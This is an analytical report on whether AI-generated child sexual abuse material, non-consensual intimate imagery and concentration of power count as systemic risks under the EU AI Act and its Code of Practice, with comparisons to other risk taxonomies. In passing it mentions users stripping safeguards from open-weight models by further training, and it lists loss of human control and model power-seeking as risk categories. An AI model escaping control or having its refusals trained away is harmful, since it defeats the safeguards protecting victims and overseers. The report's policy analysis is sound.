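# Sexual Abuse Imagery and Concentration of Power as Systemic Risks of General-Purpose AI

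## General-purpose AI, the two harms and the meaning of systemic risk

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that can perform many different tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering questions about chemistry, and that companies can build into many products. The harms that people attribute to these models, or fear from them, include sexual imagery of children and of adults who never agreed to it, and the concentration of economic or political power. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has a category called "systemic risk" for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives makers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the Act. It lists both harms among those that may be systemic risks.

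### Models, and who controls them

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, as the European Commission quotes it, requires "significant generality". The model must competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and others must be able to integrate it into a variety of further systems. A program that only plays chess does not qualify. Generative models produce text, images, audio or video, and the Act's *Recital 99* gives large generative models as a typical example of general-purpose models. Not every generative tool is general-purpose, however. A nudification tool, a service or app that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual image, does only one thing, even if it runs on a general-purpose model.

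Developers train a model by feeding it enormous numbers of examples and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its output follows the patterns in the data. They can then fine-tune it in a shorter second round of training, which adapts it to particular uses and can teach it to refuse some requests. Most people never handle the weights directly. They use what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls a system, which combines a model with a chat window, filters and other software. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that contains it.

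A developer's control over a model depends on where the weights are stored. The weights of a hosted model stay on a company's servers, and every request passes through them, so the company can keep records, block a request or an output, close an account, and correct a fault for every user at once. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies, take the copies back, or make anyone install an update. Users can delete the filters, or train the model a little further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can remove a harmful version, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already saved a copy can post it elsewhere.

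The maker of an open-weight model therefore has to do most of its safety work before release. It can choose what goes into the training data, test the model, and release it to larger and larger groups. The choice of data seems to matter most. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful examples before training can be ten times as effective against later harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

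The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts find child sexual abuse imagery online and work to get it taken down. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes dark-web forums whose members warn one another not to use hosted models because the hosting company's records could identify them. Some of these forums ban anyone who tries to use one. This is decent evidence that hosting deters people who fear arrest. But a hosted service can still be unsafe if the company doesn't use the control it has, and the IWF complains that some companies have launched generative tools without adequate safeguards.

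### Two kinds of sexual abuse imagery

Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, is sexual imagery of children, whether a camera or an AI model produced it. National laws vary on whether AI-generated imagery counts, but child-protection bodies mostly agree that it does. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) states that sexualised images of children are CSAM when AI tools generated or manipulated them. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, likewise include both wholly synthetic pictures and "deepfakes", by which they mean real photographs or footage altered with AI.

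Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual or nude imagery of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. It need not involve AI. A man who posts a private nude photograph of his former partner has shared NCII, and so has a man who runs a co-worker's profile picture through a nudification tool and shares the result. The term "sexual abuse imagery" covers both CSAM and NCII.

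Consent separates the two. A sexual image of a child is always abusive because a child cannot consent, whereas an adult may have consented, and the picture may not show whether she did. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, a 2024 paper on fake images of people, also sets child abuse imagery apart because people see creating it as a harm, even if the maker never shows it to anyone. The paper found no jurisdiction that punished people for privately storing and viewing any other type of generated likeness, but this has since changed. The IWF reports that South Korea made it a crime to possess or view sexual deepfakes after a wave of them in its schools and universities in 2024.

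### Who the victims are

An AI-generated sexual image can have a real victim, contrary to a common argument, even though the events in it never took place. This is clearest when other people can recognise the person shown. An ordinary clothed photograph is enough to make such an image. One American girl, whose classmates had used a nudification tool on her picture when she was 14, said it brought "the same shame and the same guilt" as a real photograph, although the body was not hers. Adults face the same humiliation, and often a threat to their livelihood as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes people using sexual fakes to damage careers, drive someone out of politics or journalism, and abuse a partner, with women and girls as the overwhelming majority of targets. Labelling an image "AI-generated" does not undo the harm, because the harm does not depend on deceiving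 the viewer.

Another group of victims is people whose past abuse was photographed. One of them, known to the IWF's analysts as "Olivia", is now in her twenties. Someone she trusted abused her when she was between three and eight, and the pictures spread widely. Offenders have since trained models on them and given the models away so that others can produce new scenes of her. Another survivor, whom *The Guardian* called Megan, feared that altered images might make it look as if she had enjoyed the abuse.

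It is hard to say how much suffering AI adds to what such people already endure. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which the IWF cites, nearly 70% of survivors constantly feared that somebody who had seen their images would recognise them. The survey predates today's generative models, so it measures the effect of circulating images, not of AI. Ó Ciardha and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether AI imagery causes its own pattern of trauma. They consider the known psychological harms almost certain to persist when offenders multiply or alter existing abuse images, which seems a safe inference.

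Offenders also extort children with fabricated intimate images, whereas this kind of extortion used to require a real one. The offender threatens to send the fake to the child's parents or friends unless the child pays or supplies real sexual images, so a fake can lead directly to new photographed abuse. The IWF has heard from girls in this position who were terrified of what their families would see. Research on sexual extortion in general has linked it to self-harm and suicide.

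There is real disagreement about whether imagery that shows no identifiable child is harmful. The philosophers Moen and Sterri suggested in 2018, before the current generation of models, that material made without any real child might not be inherently harmful and might even keep some people from offending. Ó Ciardha and colleagues give several counterarguments of varying strength. They point out that a dataset used to train popular image models contained links to actual CSAM, so real abuse may have contributed even to images that show no identifiable child. They add that investigators lose time trying to identify children who do not exist while real children wait for help. Neither point depends on how the images affect viewers.

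The psychological claim, that synthetic material leads people to commit worse offences, has weaker support. In a Finnish group's survey of CSAM users, which the IWF cites, 37% said they had sought contact with a child after viewing such material. But a survey of people who already use CSAM cannot show that viewing it caused them to seek contact. Some population studies have also found that wider access to pornography, including CSAM, is associated with lower rates of sexual offending. Ó Ciardha and colleagues acknowledge those studies and rightly note that they were not controlled experiments either. Training data and police work therefore provide stronger reasons to oppose wholly synthetic material than escalation does.

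### Concentration of power

Concentration of power is the gathering of economic, political or military power among a few people, companies or states. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 academic documents and lists it as one of thirteen categories of risk. The category concerns the power of those who possess or control AI.

Concentration of power takes an economic form when a few firms control an input that everyone else needs. Maham and Küspert (2023) foresaw this in *Governing General Purpose AI*, because general-purpose models were becoming the foundation for other companies' products, yet almost all of them came from a handful of developers. Such firms can decide who gets access, and they may keep much of the economic gain. Their number stays small partly because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds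 of millions of dollars.

In its political form, concentration of power lets a few people rule without the consent of others. Governments have always depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate, and AI that could do their work would weaken that check. Military power belongs mostly under this heading because rulers can use force in place of consent. The economic and political forms can occur separately, since a company may dominate its market and still obey the courts, and a dictator may rule a country with almost no technology industry. They can also reinforce each other, as when a company grows too important for public institutions to restrain.

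Releasing a model's weights makes abuse imagery harder to prevent, for the reasons above. But it also lets companies and countries build on a model they could never have afforded to train, which reduces the power of the few firms that can. A policy that reduces one of the two harms may well make the other worse.

### Three meanings of "systemic"

In finance, a systemic risk is the risk that one failure sets off others until the whole system collapses. For example, when a bank defaults, its lenders may be unable to pay their own debts, and frightened depositors may withdraw their money from banks that had been sound. The risk is systemic because the institutions are connected, so a fraud that ruined as many people one at a time would not qualify.

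Writers on AI often use "systemic" more loosely, to describe a harm that spreads through society as the technology spreads, with no single breaking point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word roughly this way. The systemic risks it describes arise from how AI changes people's behaviour, organisations and social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities", and its two main examples are labour market disruption and loss of human autonomy.

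In the AI Act, "systemic risk" means, in brief, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. This is nearly the opposite of the report's meaning, because the Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, whereas the report attributes it mostly to other factors. A biological weapon built with a model's help can be a systemic risk under EU law, but the report classifies it as malicious use, along with AI-generated sexual imagery.

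The two harms do not fit all these meanings equally well. Concentration of power easily fits the second. It also partly fits the first, because a fault in one dominant model could appear in thousands of products at once. Sexual abuse imagery looks more like many separate crimes, each with its own offender and victim, but it also affects people whom nobody has targeted. The Children's Commissioner for England, whose findings the IWF quotes, found that girls were cutting back their presence online to keep themselves safe, and compared this to girls avoiding walking home alone at night.

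### Catastrophes, accidents and an odd pairing

A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or comparable damage from one event or a short chain of events. The standard example is a novice who makes a biological weapon with a model's guidance. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models could provide such help. An accident risk is a risk that an AI system fails or acts outside its instructions and causes unintended harm, as when a hospital relies on a model's confident but false medical advice. The categories overlap because a system's complete escape from human control could be both an accident and a catastrophe.

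Neither of the two harms fits these descriptions well. Abuse imagery usually exists because somebody wanted it, and it harms people individually. Power can concentrate over many years while every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. The Code of Practice names four risks that signatories must always assess if their models are capable enough to fall under the AI Act's systemic-risk rules, and neither harm is among them. The four are loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

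Sexual abuse imagery and concentration of power are both on the Code's longer list of harms that may count as systemic. Hotlines already count sexual abuse imagery, and police in many countries arrest people for it. Concentration of power is gradual, much of what leads to it is lawful, and people disagree about whether it is happening and when it would become a harm. The question is why European rules group two such different problems together, and whether there are good reasons to treat both differently from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

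## How EU law decides which harms are systemic risks

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the systemic risks their models may pose in the EU. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The Act defines systemic risk and gives some examples in its preamble, but it does not list the risks and leaves much of the rest to a code of practice. Companies therefore largely classify the risks themselves, and that classification determines whether this part of the law requires them to do anything about abuse imagery.

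### The definition and its examples

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's maker through the businesses that build on it to the people who use their products.

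The condition about the market is broad enough to include harm to fundamental rights. The condition about capabilities is harder to apply, because Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, and that standard changes as the technology improves. A skill that only the best models had in 2024 may be common by 2027, and it is unclear whether a risk that depends on that skill would then still count as systemic.

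The meaning of "specific" is also unclear. On a strict reading, a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities only if weaker models do not already pose it. On a looser reading, a risk qualifies if the capabilities of the most advanced models contribute to it, even if weaker models also contribute. Much of the argument over abuse imagery depends on which reading is right.

Recital 110 of the Act supports the looser reading. A recital is a paragraph of the preamble that courts use to interpret a law, though it cannot create duties by itself. Recital 110's examples of systemic risks include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content". It also mentions harmful bias and threats to privacy. People complained about biased and false output long before the current generation of models, so these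 examples make little sense if a systemic risk has to be new to the most advanced models.

Abuse imagery fits "illegal content" fairly well, at least where the law forbids it, although the recital refers to spreading such content, not making it. The recital does not mention concentration of power. Its nearest examples are negative effects on democratic processes and on "public and economic security". Under the recital, systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach. They also depend on two factors that matter a great deal for abuse imagery: how a company releases a model and how easily users can remove its safeguards.

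### Which models the duty covers

A provider has to look for systemic risks only if its model counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if benchmarks or other technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel.

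To avoid disputes over each model, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of such models. Providers of smaller general-purpose models, which start at about 10^23 operations, must meet requirements on transparency and copyright but not on systemic risk.

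Training compute roughly indicates a model's general ability, but it is a poor guide to whether the model can make abuse imagery. A specialised image generator may need only a small fraction of 10^25 operations. Unless the Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk, its maker has no duty to assess systemic risks, however many people use it to make fake nudes. The systemic-risk rules therefore miss many of the tools that offenders use, regardless of what the Code says about abuse imagery.

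The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter worried instead that the threshold would cover too many models. In a July 2025 statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 providers and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and look into measures other than compute. They also asked it to say that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". That would mean adopting the strict reading of Article 3(65), and the request suggests that the law did not already clearly require that reading.

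### How a provider draws up its list

Measure 2.1 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns the definition into a procedure that combines a fixed list of risks with an assessment by the provider.

The fixed list, in Appendix 1.4, contains the four specified systemic risks. Each has a fairly narrow description:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.* The model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to acquire such weapons.
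- *Loss of control.* People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence.* The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation.* The model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Every signatory with a model in the class has to treat these four as systemic risks. It may later conclude that its model poses little danger of a biological attack, but it still has to assess that risk.

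For everything else, the provider first lists the risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. It works from five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which match the harms in Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, economic security, non-human welfare, concentration of power, CSAM and NCII. Concentration of power and sexual abuse imagery appear nowhere else in the Code's classification.

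The provider must also consider evidence about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. It must do the same with relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can therefore influence the list without amending the Code. If it published evidence that people were using a certain kind of model to make CSAM, signatories with similar models would have to consider that evidence.

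Next, the provider analyses the nature of each risk, using the characteristics in Appendix 1.2, and its sources, using the list in Appendix 1.3. The sources relevant to abuse imagery include the ability to process images and video, weak defences against people who remove safeguards, the way a company releases its model, and the number of users. The final Code also lists capabilities "that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", which were not in the corresponding list in the March 2025 draft.

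The list of sources is less helpful for concentration of power. It includes the ability to automate AI research, to make long-term plans and to operate autonomously, all of which could give a company or government an advantage over everyone else. It also includes "power-seeking", but this means a tendency of the model, not the ambitions of its owner. The list doesn't directly cover who owns a model, how many competitors the owner has, or whether customers could switch to another supplier.

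Finally, the provider decides which of the risks on its list are systemic. It must develop scenarios for those risks, analyse them, and decide whether they are acceptable, but it can skip these steps for any risk it rules out. For concentration of power, this means a dominant company has to judge whether its own dominance is a danger to society, and companies are unlikely to judge that well. The AI Office can examine the company's reasons, but only if it has enough staff and information.

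### Testing the two harms

Appendix 1.2 lists three essential characteristics of systemic risks, which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65), and six contributing ones. Suppose a company is about to release a large hosted model that generates text and pictures, and has put both harms on its list.

Abuse imagery probably has a significant enough impact, because the definition counts harm to fundamental rights and the imagery violates the privacy and dignity of the people shown. The harm can also spread along the value chain. If a model has weak safeguards, a fault in it can reappear in many apps, and someone may build a nudification tool on it.

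The risk of abuse imagery may not meet the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Older and smaller image models can already produce convincing abuse imagery, and offenders have trained some of them for that purpose. On the strict reading, the company can therefore conclude that the risk is not systemic and end its assessment, even though its new model may well produce such images.

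On the looser reading, the company has to consider what its new model adds. The model might produce longer and more realistic video, or turn an ordinary request into a finished picture without the technical skill that older tools required. It could also give this ability to millions of people who would never have installed an image generator at home, but reach alone does not satisfy the requirement. A text-only model might add very little, whereas a leading video model might add a lot.

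The specified systemic risks would face a similar problem if the Code described them more broadly, because criminals can write phishing emails with quite weak models and propagandists do not need the best model to produce lies. The Code avoids this problem by specifying large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks and the strategic distortion of behaviour. Its drafters could have described abuse imagery in the same way, for example as the risk that a model makes it much easier to produce realistic sexual video of identifiable people. The existence of older tools therefore does not show that abuse imagery could never have been a specified risk.

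Concentration of power meets the capability requirement more easily than sexual abuse imagery does. A company gains an economic advantage over its rivals partly because its model can do things that theirs cannot, and a ruler could not have replaced officials and soldiers with the AI of a few years ago. A large shift in economic power would affect the EU market, and dependence on one supplier can spread through all the businesses that build on its model. Causation is harder to establish because power also depends on chips, capital, data and existing customers, so it is hard to say how much of the risk comes from any one model.

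The six contributing characteristics give a more even result. The judgements in the table below are rough, and a provider could reasonably dispute some of them.

| Contributing characteristic | Sexual abuse imagery | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Increases with capabilities | Partly. Better models make more realistic images and video, but older ones already do serious harm. | Yes, especially if AI can replace employees, officials or soldiers. |
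| Increases with reach | Yes. More users include more people who might misuse the model. | Yes. More customers come to depend on the same provider. |
| Happens quickly | Yes. An offender can make and share an image within minutes. | Usually not, though someone could seize political power suddenly. |
| Compounds or cascades | To some extent. Fake images can lead to extortion and then to new abuse. | Yes. Wealth can buy political influence, which can protect wealth. |
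| Hard to reverse | Yes. Nobody can recall every copy of an image or an open-weight model. | Probably. Powerful people can block attempts to restrain them. |
| A few actors cause disproportionate harm | Yes. One offender can target many people, and one released model can serve many offenders. | Yes. A few people or companies gain power over everyone else. |

The Code does not say how many of these characteristics a risk needs, or how much weight each should have. Abuse imagery could have all six and still not qualify as a systemic risk because it lacks an essential characteristic. A company that wanted to exclude it would therefore rely on the strict reading of "specific". A company that wanted to exclude concentration of power would more likely argue that the risk does not come from its model.

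### From the first draft to the final Code

The final procedure is a compromise reached after eight months of argument. In November 2024 the chairs of the drafting groups, among them Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert and Matthias Samwald, published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). It listed six risks for signatories to treat as systemic: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Abuse imagery was not on the list, but the drafters asked readers how the classification should deal with AI-generated CSAM and NCII.

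The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December, listed five "selected" systemic risks, with automated AI research now included under loss of human oversight. CSAM and NCII appeared under "additional risks for consideration". Concentration of power still had no entry of its own, though the additional risks included failures caused by society's reliance on a small number of models.

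The December draft also explained how the drafters chose the risks. Besides the legal definition, they considered whether major international documents recognised a risk, whether a model's provider could meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to assess parts of it. These are sensible criteria for writing workable rules, but they are not in Article 3(65). A harm can be serious and widespread even if nobody has yet found a good way for providers to test for it.

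In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed discrimination from the selected risks, leaving the four that are in the final Code. It renamed the remaining risks "other types of risks for potential consideration". These included CSAM and NCII, as examples of risks to fundamental rights, but not concentration of power. Signatories had to select other risks that they could reasonably foresee and that were specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

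Critics objected at once. The Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's definition expressly covers fundamental rights. CAIDP, a policy group that had taken part in the drafting, complained that assessing such risks had become "optional". That was only a slight exaggeration. Providers would still have had to select any other risk that met the conditions, but they would have decided for themselves whether a risk met them.

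Later that month, several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The signatories included the European Parliament's lead negotiator and the former Spanish minister who had represented the member states. They said that they had never meant to let providers ignore risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and that a code of practice could not narrow a law the legislature had passed. They mentioned illegal content but did not name CSAM or NCII.

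In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Avaaz, ARTICLE 19 and others told Virkkunen that the draft was treating the protection of children as optional. They also warned that outside assessors would look only at the risks a provider had identified, and that a provider could refuse to tell the businesses building on its model about any risk it had not selected.

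Hugging Face objected to the list for a different reason. *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, argued that providers would focus so much on the selected risks that they would neglect others with better evidence. Hugging Face also objected to the March draft, saying that the selected risks would exclude smaller companies and researchers from developing the technology. The company distributes open-weight models, so it has an interest in lighter rules for them, but its point about evidence applies to abuse imagery, which people were already making and sharing.

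The drafters gave each side something in the final Code of July 2025. They dropped the phrase "potential consideration" and made the search for other risks a required step. They also added concentration of power to the examples, although neither letter had asked for it. But they kept the four selected risks, now called "specified", and made the capability test an essential characteristic of every other systemic risk.

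*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), an analysis for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, welcomes the result because the final version of the Code "does not distinguish between systemic risks". That seems too generous. The Code does require providers to follow the same basic steps for every risk they identify as systemic, but only four risks are certain to be identified that way, and providers decide whether any others are. Torchio and Goodger are right that signatories now have to analyse whether CSAM is a systemic risk, but signatories do not have to conclude that it is.

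### The drafters' reasons and the replies

The drafters and their critics argued about abuse imagery, discrimination and fundamental rights in general, but their reasons do not apply equally well to all three. Neither side said much about concentration of power.

One reason, according to *Civil society's urgent warning*, was that the drafters wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The letter argues that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited made a serious attempt to deal with human rights and CSAM. This objection is legally convincing, because if the law required only what companies had already chosen to do, they could escape any duty by neglecting it. Existing practice is a better guide to when rules can be enforced, since regulators can start sooner if tests already exist.

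Another reason for leaving out some risks was that the harms arise downstream, when other companies build products on a model or when people use those products. The March draft said the omitted risks were serious but that other rules dealt with them better. It mentioned the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation on personal data, the Digital Services Act on online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act on the largest digital companies. The civil society groups answered that the AI Act gives model makers their own duty, whatever duties other companies have. They added that risks to fundamental rights depend partly on how a company trains and fine-tunes its model.

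The critics have the stronger argument on abuse imagery. The model's maker chooses the training data and decides whether to release the weights, and nobody downstream can undo those choices. The Digital Services Act can make a social network remove an image, but it does little about someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. The drafters have a stronger case on discrimination, because the harm often depends on whether an employer or a bank uses the model to make decisions. Their case is also fairly strong for the economic form of concentration of power, because competition authorities can examine a whole market, which is beyond the scope of a test of one model. But competition law is not meant to stop a government from using AI to escape democratic control.

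The drafters' main legal reason was the capability test, and they said in March that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The Act's negotiators replied that the drafters had confused which models belong in the special class with which risks their providers must assess. They argued that capabilities help determine whether a model is in the class, but that the provider of any model in it must assess all the systemic risks the model may pose, including those to fundamental rights. They compared this to the Digital Services Act, which uses a platform's size to determine whether the strictest rules apply and then requires the platform to examine a broad range of harms. The civil society groups agreed and pointed out that Article 51 allows the Commission to classify a model by its impact as well as its capabilities.

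The Act's wording is a problem for the negotiators' view. The words about high-impact capabilities appear in the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), not only in the rules for classifying models, so a court could not simply ignore them. But the strict reading leaves several of the examples in Recital 110 with little purpose. It also has the odd result that a risk could stop being systemic because so many models had come to pose it.

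The looser reading fits the law as a whole better. It leaves the recital's examples with a purpose and still gives the word "specific" some effect, since a provider could exclude a harm to which its model's advanced capabilities add nothing. On this reading, a provider could not exclude abuse imagery just because older tools exist, but it could if it showed that its own model made no real difference. Only the EU's courts can settle the question. Under the Code, signatories are to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of Article 3(65) and of the probability and severity of the harm. This makes it harder to dismiss a severe harm on a technicality, though it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

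### Signatories and enforcement up to December 2026

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires companies that refuse to show in some other way that they assess and reduce systemic risks. Signing does not by itself prove compliance. The project page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic as having committed to signing by 30 July 2025, and Meta as having refused. The refusal matters for abuse imagery because Meta has released some of the best-known open-weight models.

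The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not initially fine anyone for breaching them. Torchio and Goodger report that the AI Office promised signatories a one-year grace period for models released after that date, and said it would be more lenient with them in later proceedings. The grace period ended in August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

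In principle, the Commission could now challenge a provider that had left abuse imagery off its list without a good reason. Challenging a provider that had listed it, applied the strict reading and written down its conclusion would be harder, because the Commission would have to adopt the looser reading, against the advice of the experts who drafted the chapter, and then defend it in court. The Commission also needs enough people to read the reports. In 2025, the drafters recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 staff.

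The classification does not seem to have changed since July 2025. Torchio and Goodger expect a review of the Code by 2027, and they want the AI Office to use it to add further risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, to Appendix 1. The EU has also acted against abuse imagery with a ban in 2026 that does not depend on whether the harm is classed as a systemic risk.

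## How other classifications place the same harms

Under the EU's rules, the status of abuse imagery depends mostly on whether the risk is specific to advanced capabilities. Other classifications of AI risk rarely use that test. They sort harms by cause, by the area of life affected, or by how suddenly the harms arrive, so the same harm can be a crime in one scheme, a kind of toxic content in another, and missing from a third. Some of these differences come from disagreements about the harms, and others from a scheme's purpose or the method used to search for risks.

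### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks by cause. Its three categories are malicious use, when people deliberately use AI to cause harm; malfunctions, when AI fails or behaves unexpectedly; and systemic risks, which come from widespread deployment. The report places abuse imagery under malicious use, in the same section as voice-clone fraud, blackmail and identity theft.

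This is reasonable, but it draws attention to the offender and away from the company that built the tool. The report partly makes up for this in its chapter on risk management, which gives NCII as an example of a market failure. The victims suffer the psychological and social harm, so the company has too little incentive to prevent it. The report also warns that its categories overlap.

The *International AI Safety Report* series no longer lists market concentration as a systemic risk. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), each gave it a separate section. The 2025 edition listed six systemic risks: labour market disruption, a global divide in AI research, market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement.

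The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* gave two main reasons for including market concentration. A few companies would probably make most of the decisions about how to develop and deploy general-purpose AI, and those decisions would affect everyone else. If banks, hospitals and government agencies all relied on the same model, one flaw could make them fail at the same time. The report also named market concentration as a possible route to catastrophe, even without a loss of control over AI.

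The 2026 edition gives only a general reason for its shorter list. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes that after extensive consultation the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but not market concentration, as examples of what the previous edition also covered. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw says that the report reviews concentration of power, although it has no section on the subject. In its closest passage, on inequality, the report says that AI may shift income from workers to the owners of capital.

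The general reason does not justify this omission very well. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so concentration is closely tied to the frontier. Abuse imagery is less closely tied to it, since people can make it with old and fairly small models, yet it stayed in. The writers also say they focused on issues that remain particularly uncertain, and the 2025 edition had described a consensus that the market was highly concentrated. That may be why they dropped the topic, but they do not say so.

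Readers may not have lost much practical advice when the section on market concentration was dropped. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of the 2025 edition, objects that the report dealt mainly with technical ways of reducing risks. The section fits that criticism. It discussed technical standards, audits and reporting requirements, which could make a dominant model less likely to fail but would not reduce its dominance. It also acknowledged that support for smaller firms can backfire because larger competitors then buy them.

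The 2026 edition leaves broader concerns to other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) is organised largely by area of life. Child safety shares a section with autonomy and with cultural and individual flourishing. The economy has its own section, and human rights, information and democracy share another. The UN panel therefore treats child safety as a wellbeing issue, whereas Bengio's team treats abuse imagery as a criminal one.

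### Two reviews of what others have written

Uuk and colleagues built their taxonomy from academic literature. They tested two sets of search terms on samples from three databases and kept the set that returned more relevant results (about 25%, against 13% for the other). The full search found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, which left 112 documents. The team checked these thoroughly and included 86 in the review. They then read the 86 documents quickly and noted every systemic risk mentioned, along with anything that might contribute to one. This gave 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of risk.

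Power is one of the categories, and several of the sources help explain how it might become concentrated, including winner-take-all competition, dependence on particular providers, surveillance, and the use of AI by totalitarian regimes. Abuse imagery has no category of its own, though it could come under large-scale violations of fundamental rights. Deepfakes appear among the sources only as a way to produce convincing false information, which misses most of what is wrong with a fake nude, because its harm does not depend on deceiving anyone.

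The missing category is weak evidence that abuse imagery is not systemic. The search combined terms for AI with phrases such as "catastrophic risk", "existential harm" and "societal impact". Criminologists writing about offenders and psychologists writing about victims would have little reason to use those phrases, so the search would probably have missed their work. The team admits it chose the keywords after a brief, unstructured look at the literature and may have overlooked important terms.

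Uuk and colleagues acknowledge four other limitations. They searched few databases, many of the documents were not peer-reviewed, the screening involved subjective judgement, and a slower reading might turn up more risks. They also took no position on whether any of the risks were plausible. The "power" category is therefore evidence that academics who write about large-scale AI risks discuss concentration of power, but not that their worry is justified.

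The AI Risk Repository, a database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects other people's lists of risks. Its 2026 version, described in *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), contains 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. An earlier version, described in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) and updated in March 2025, had 1,612 risks from 65 taxonomies. Uuk and Slattery co-authored both the repository and the Uuk taxonomy, so the two are not fully independent.

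The repository sorts each risk in two ways. One is a causal taxonomy, which records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. If a man uses an AI tool to make a fake nude of a colleague, the harm would count as human-caused, intentional and post-deployment. A developer who unknowingly trains a model on abuse images creates an unintentional risk before deployment. Concentration of power is harder to code because a company may intend to beat its competitors without intending to weaken democracy. The coders followed the wording of the original documents, and 31% of the risks in the earlier version of the repository had no clearly specified intent.

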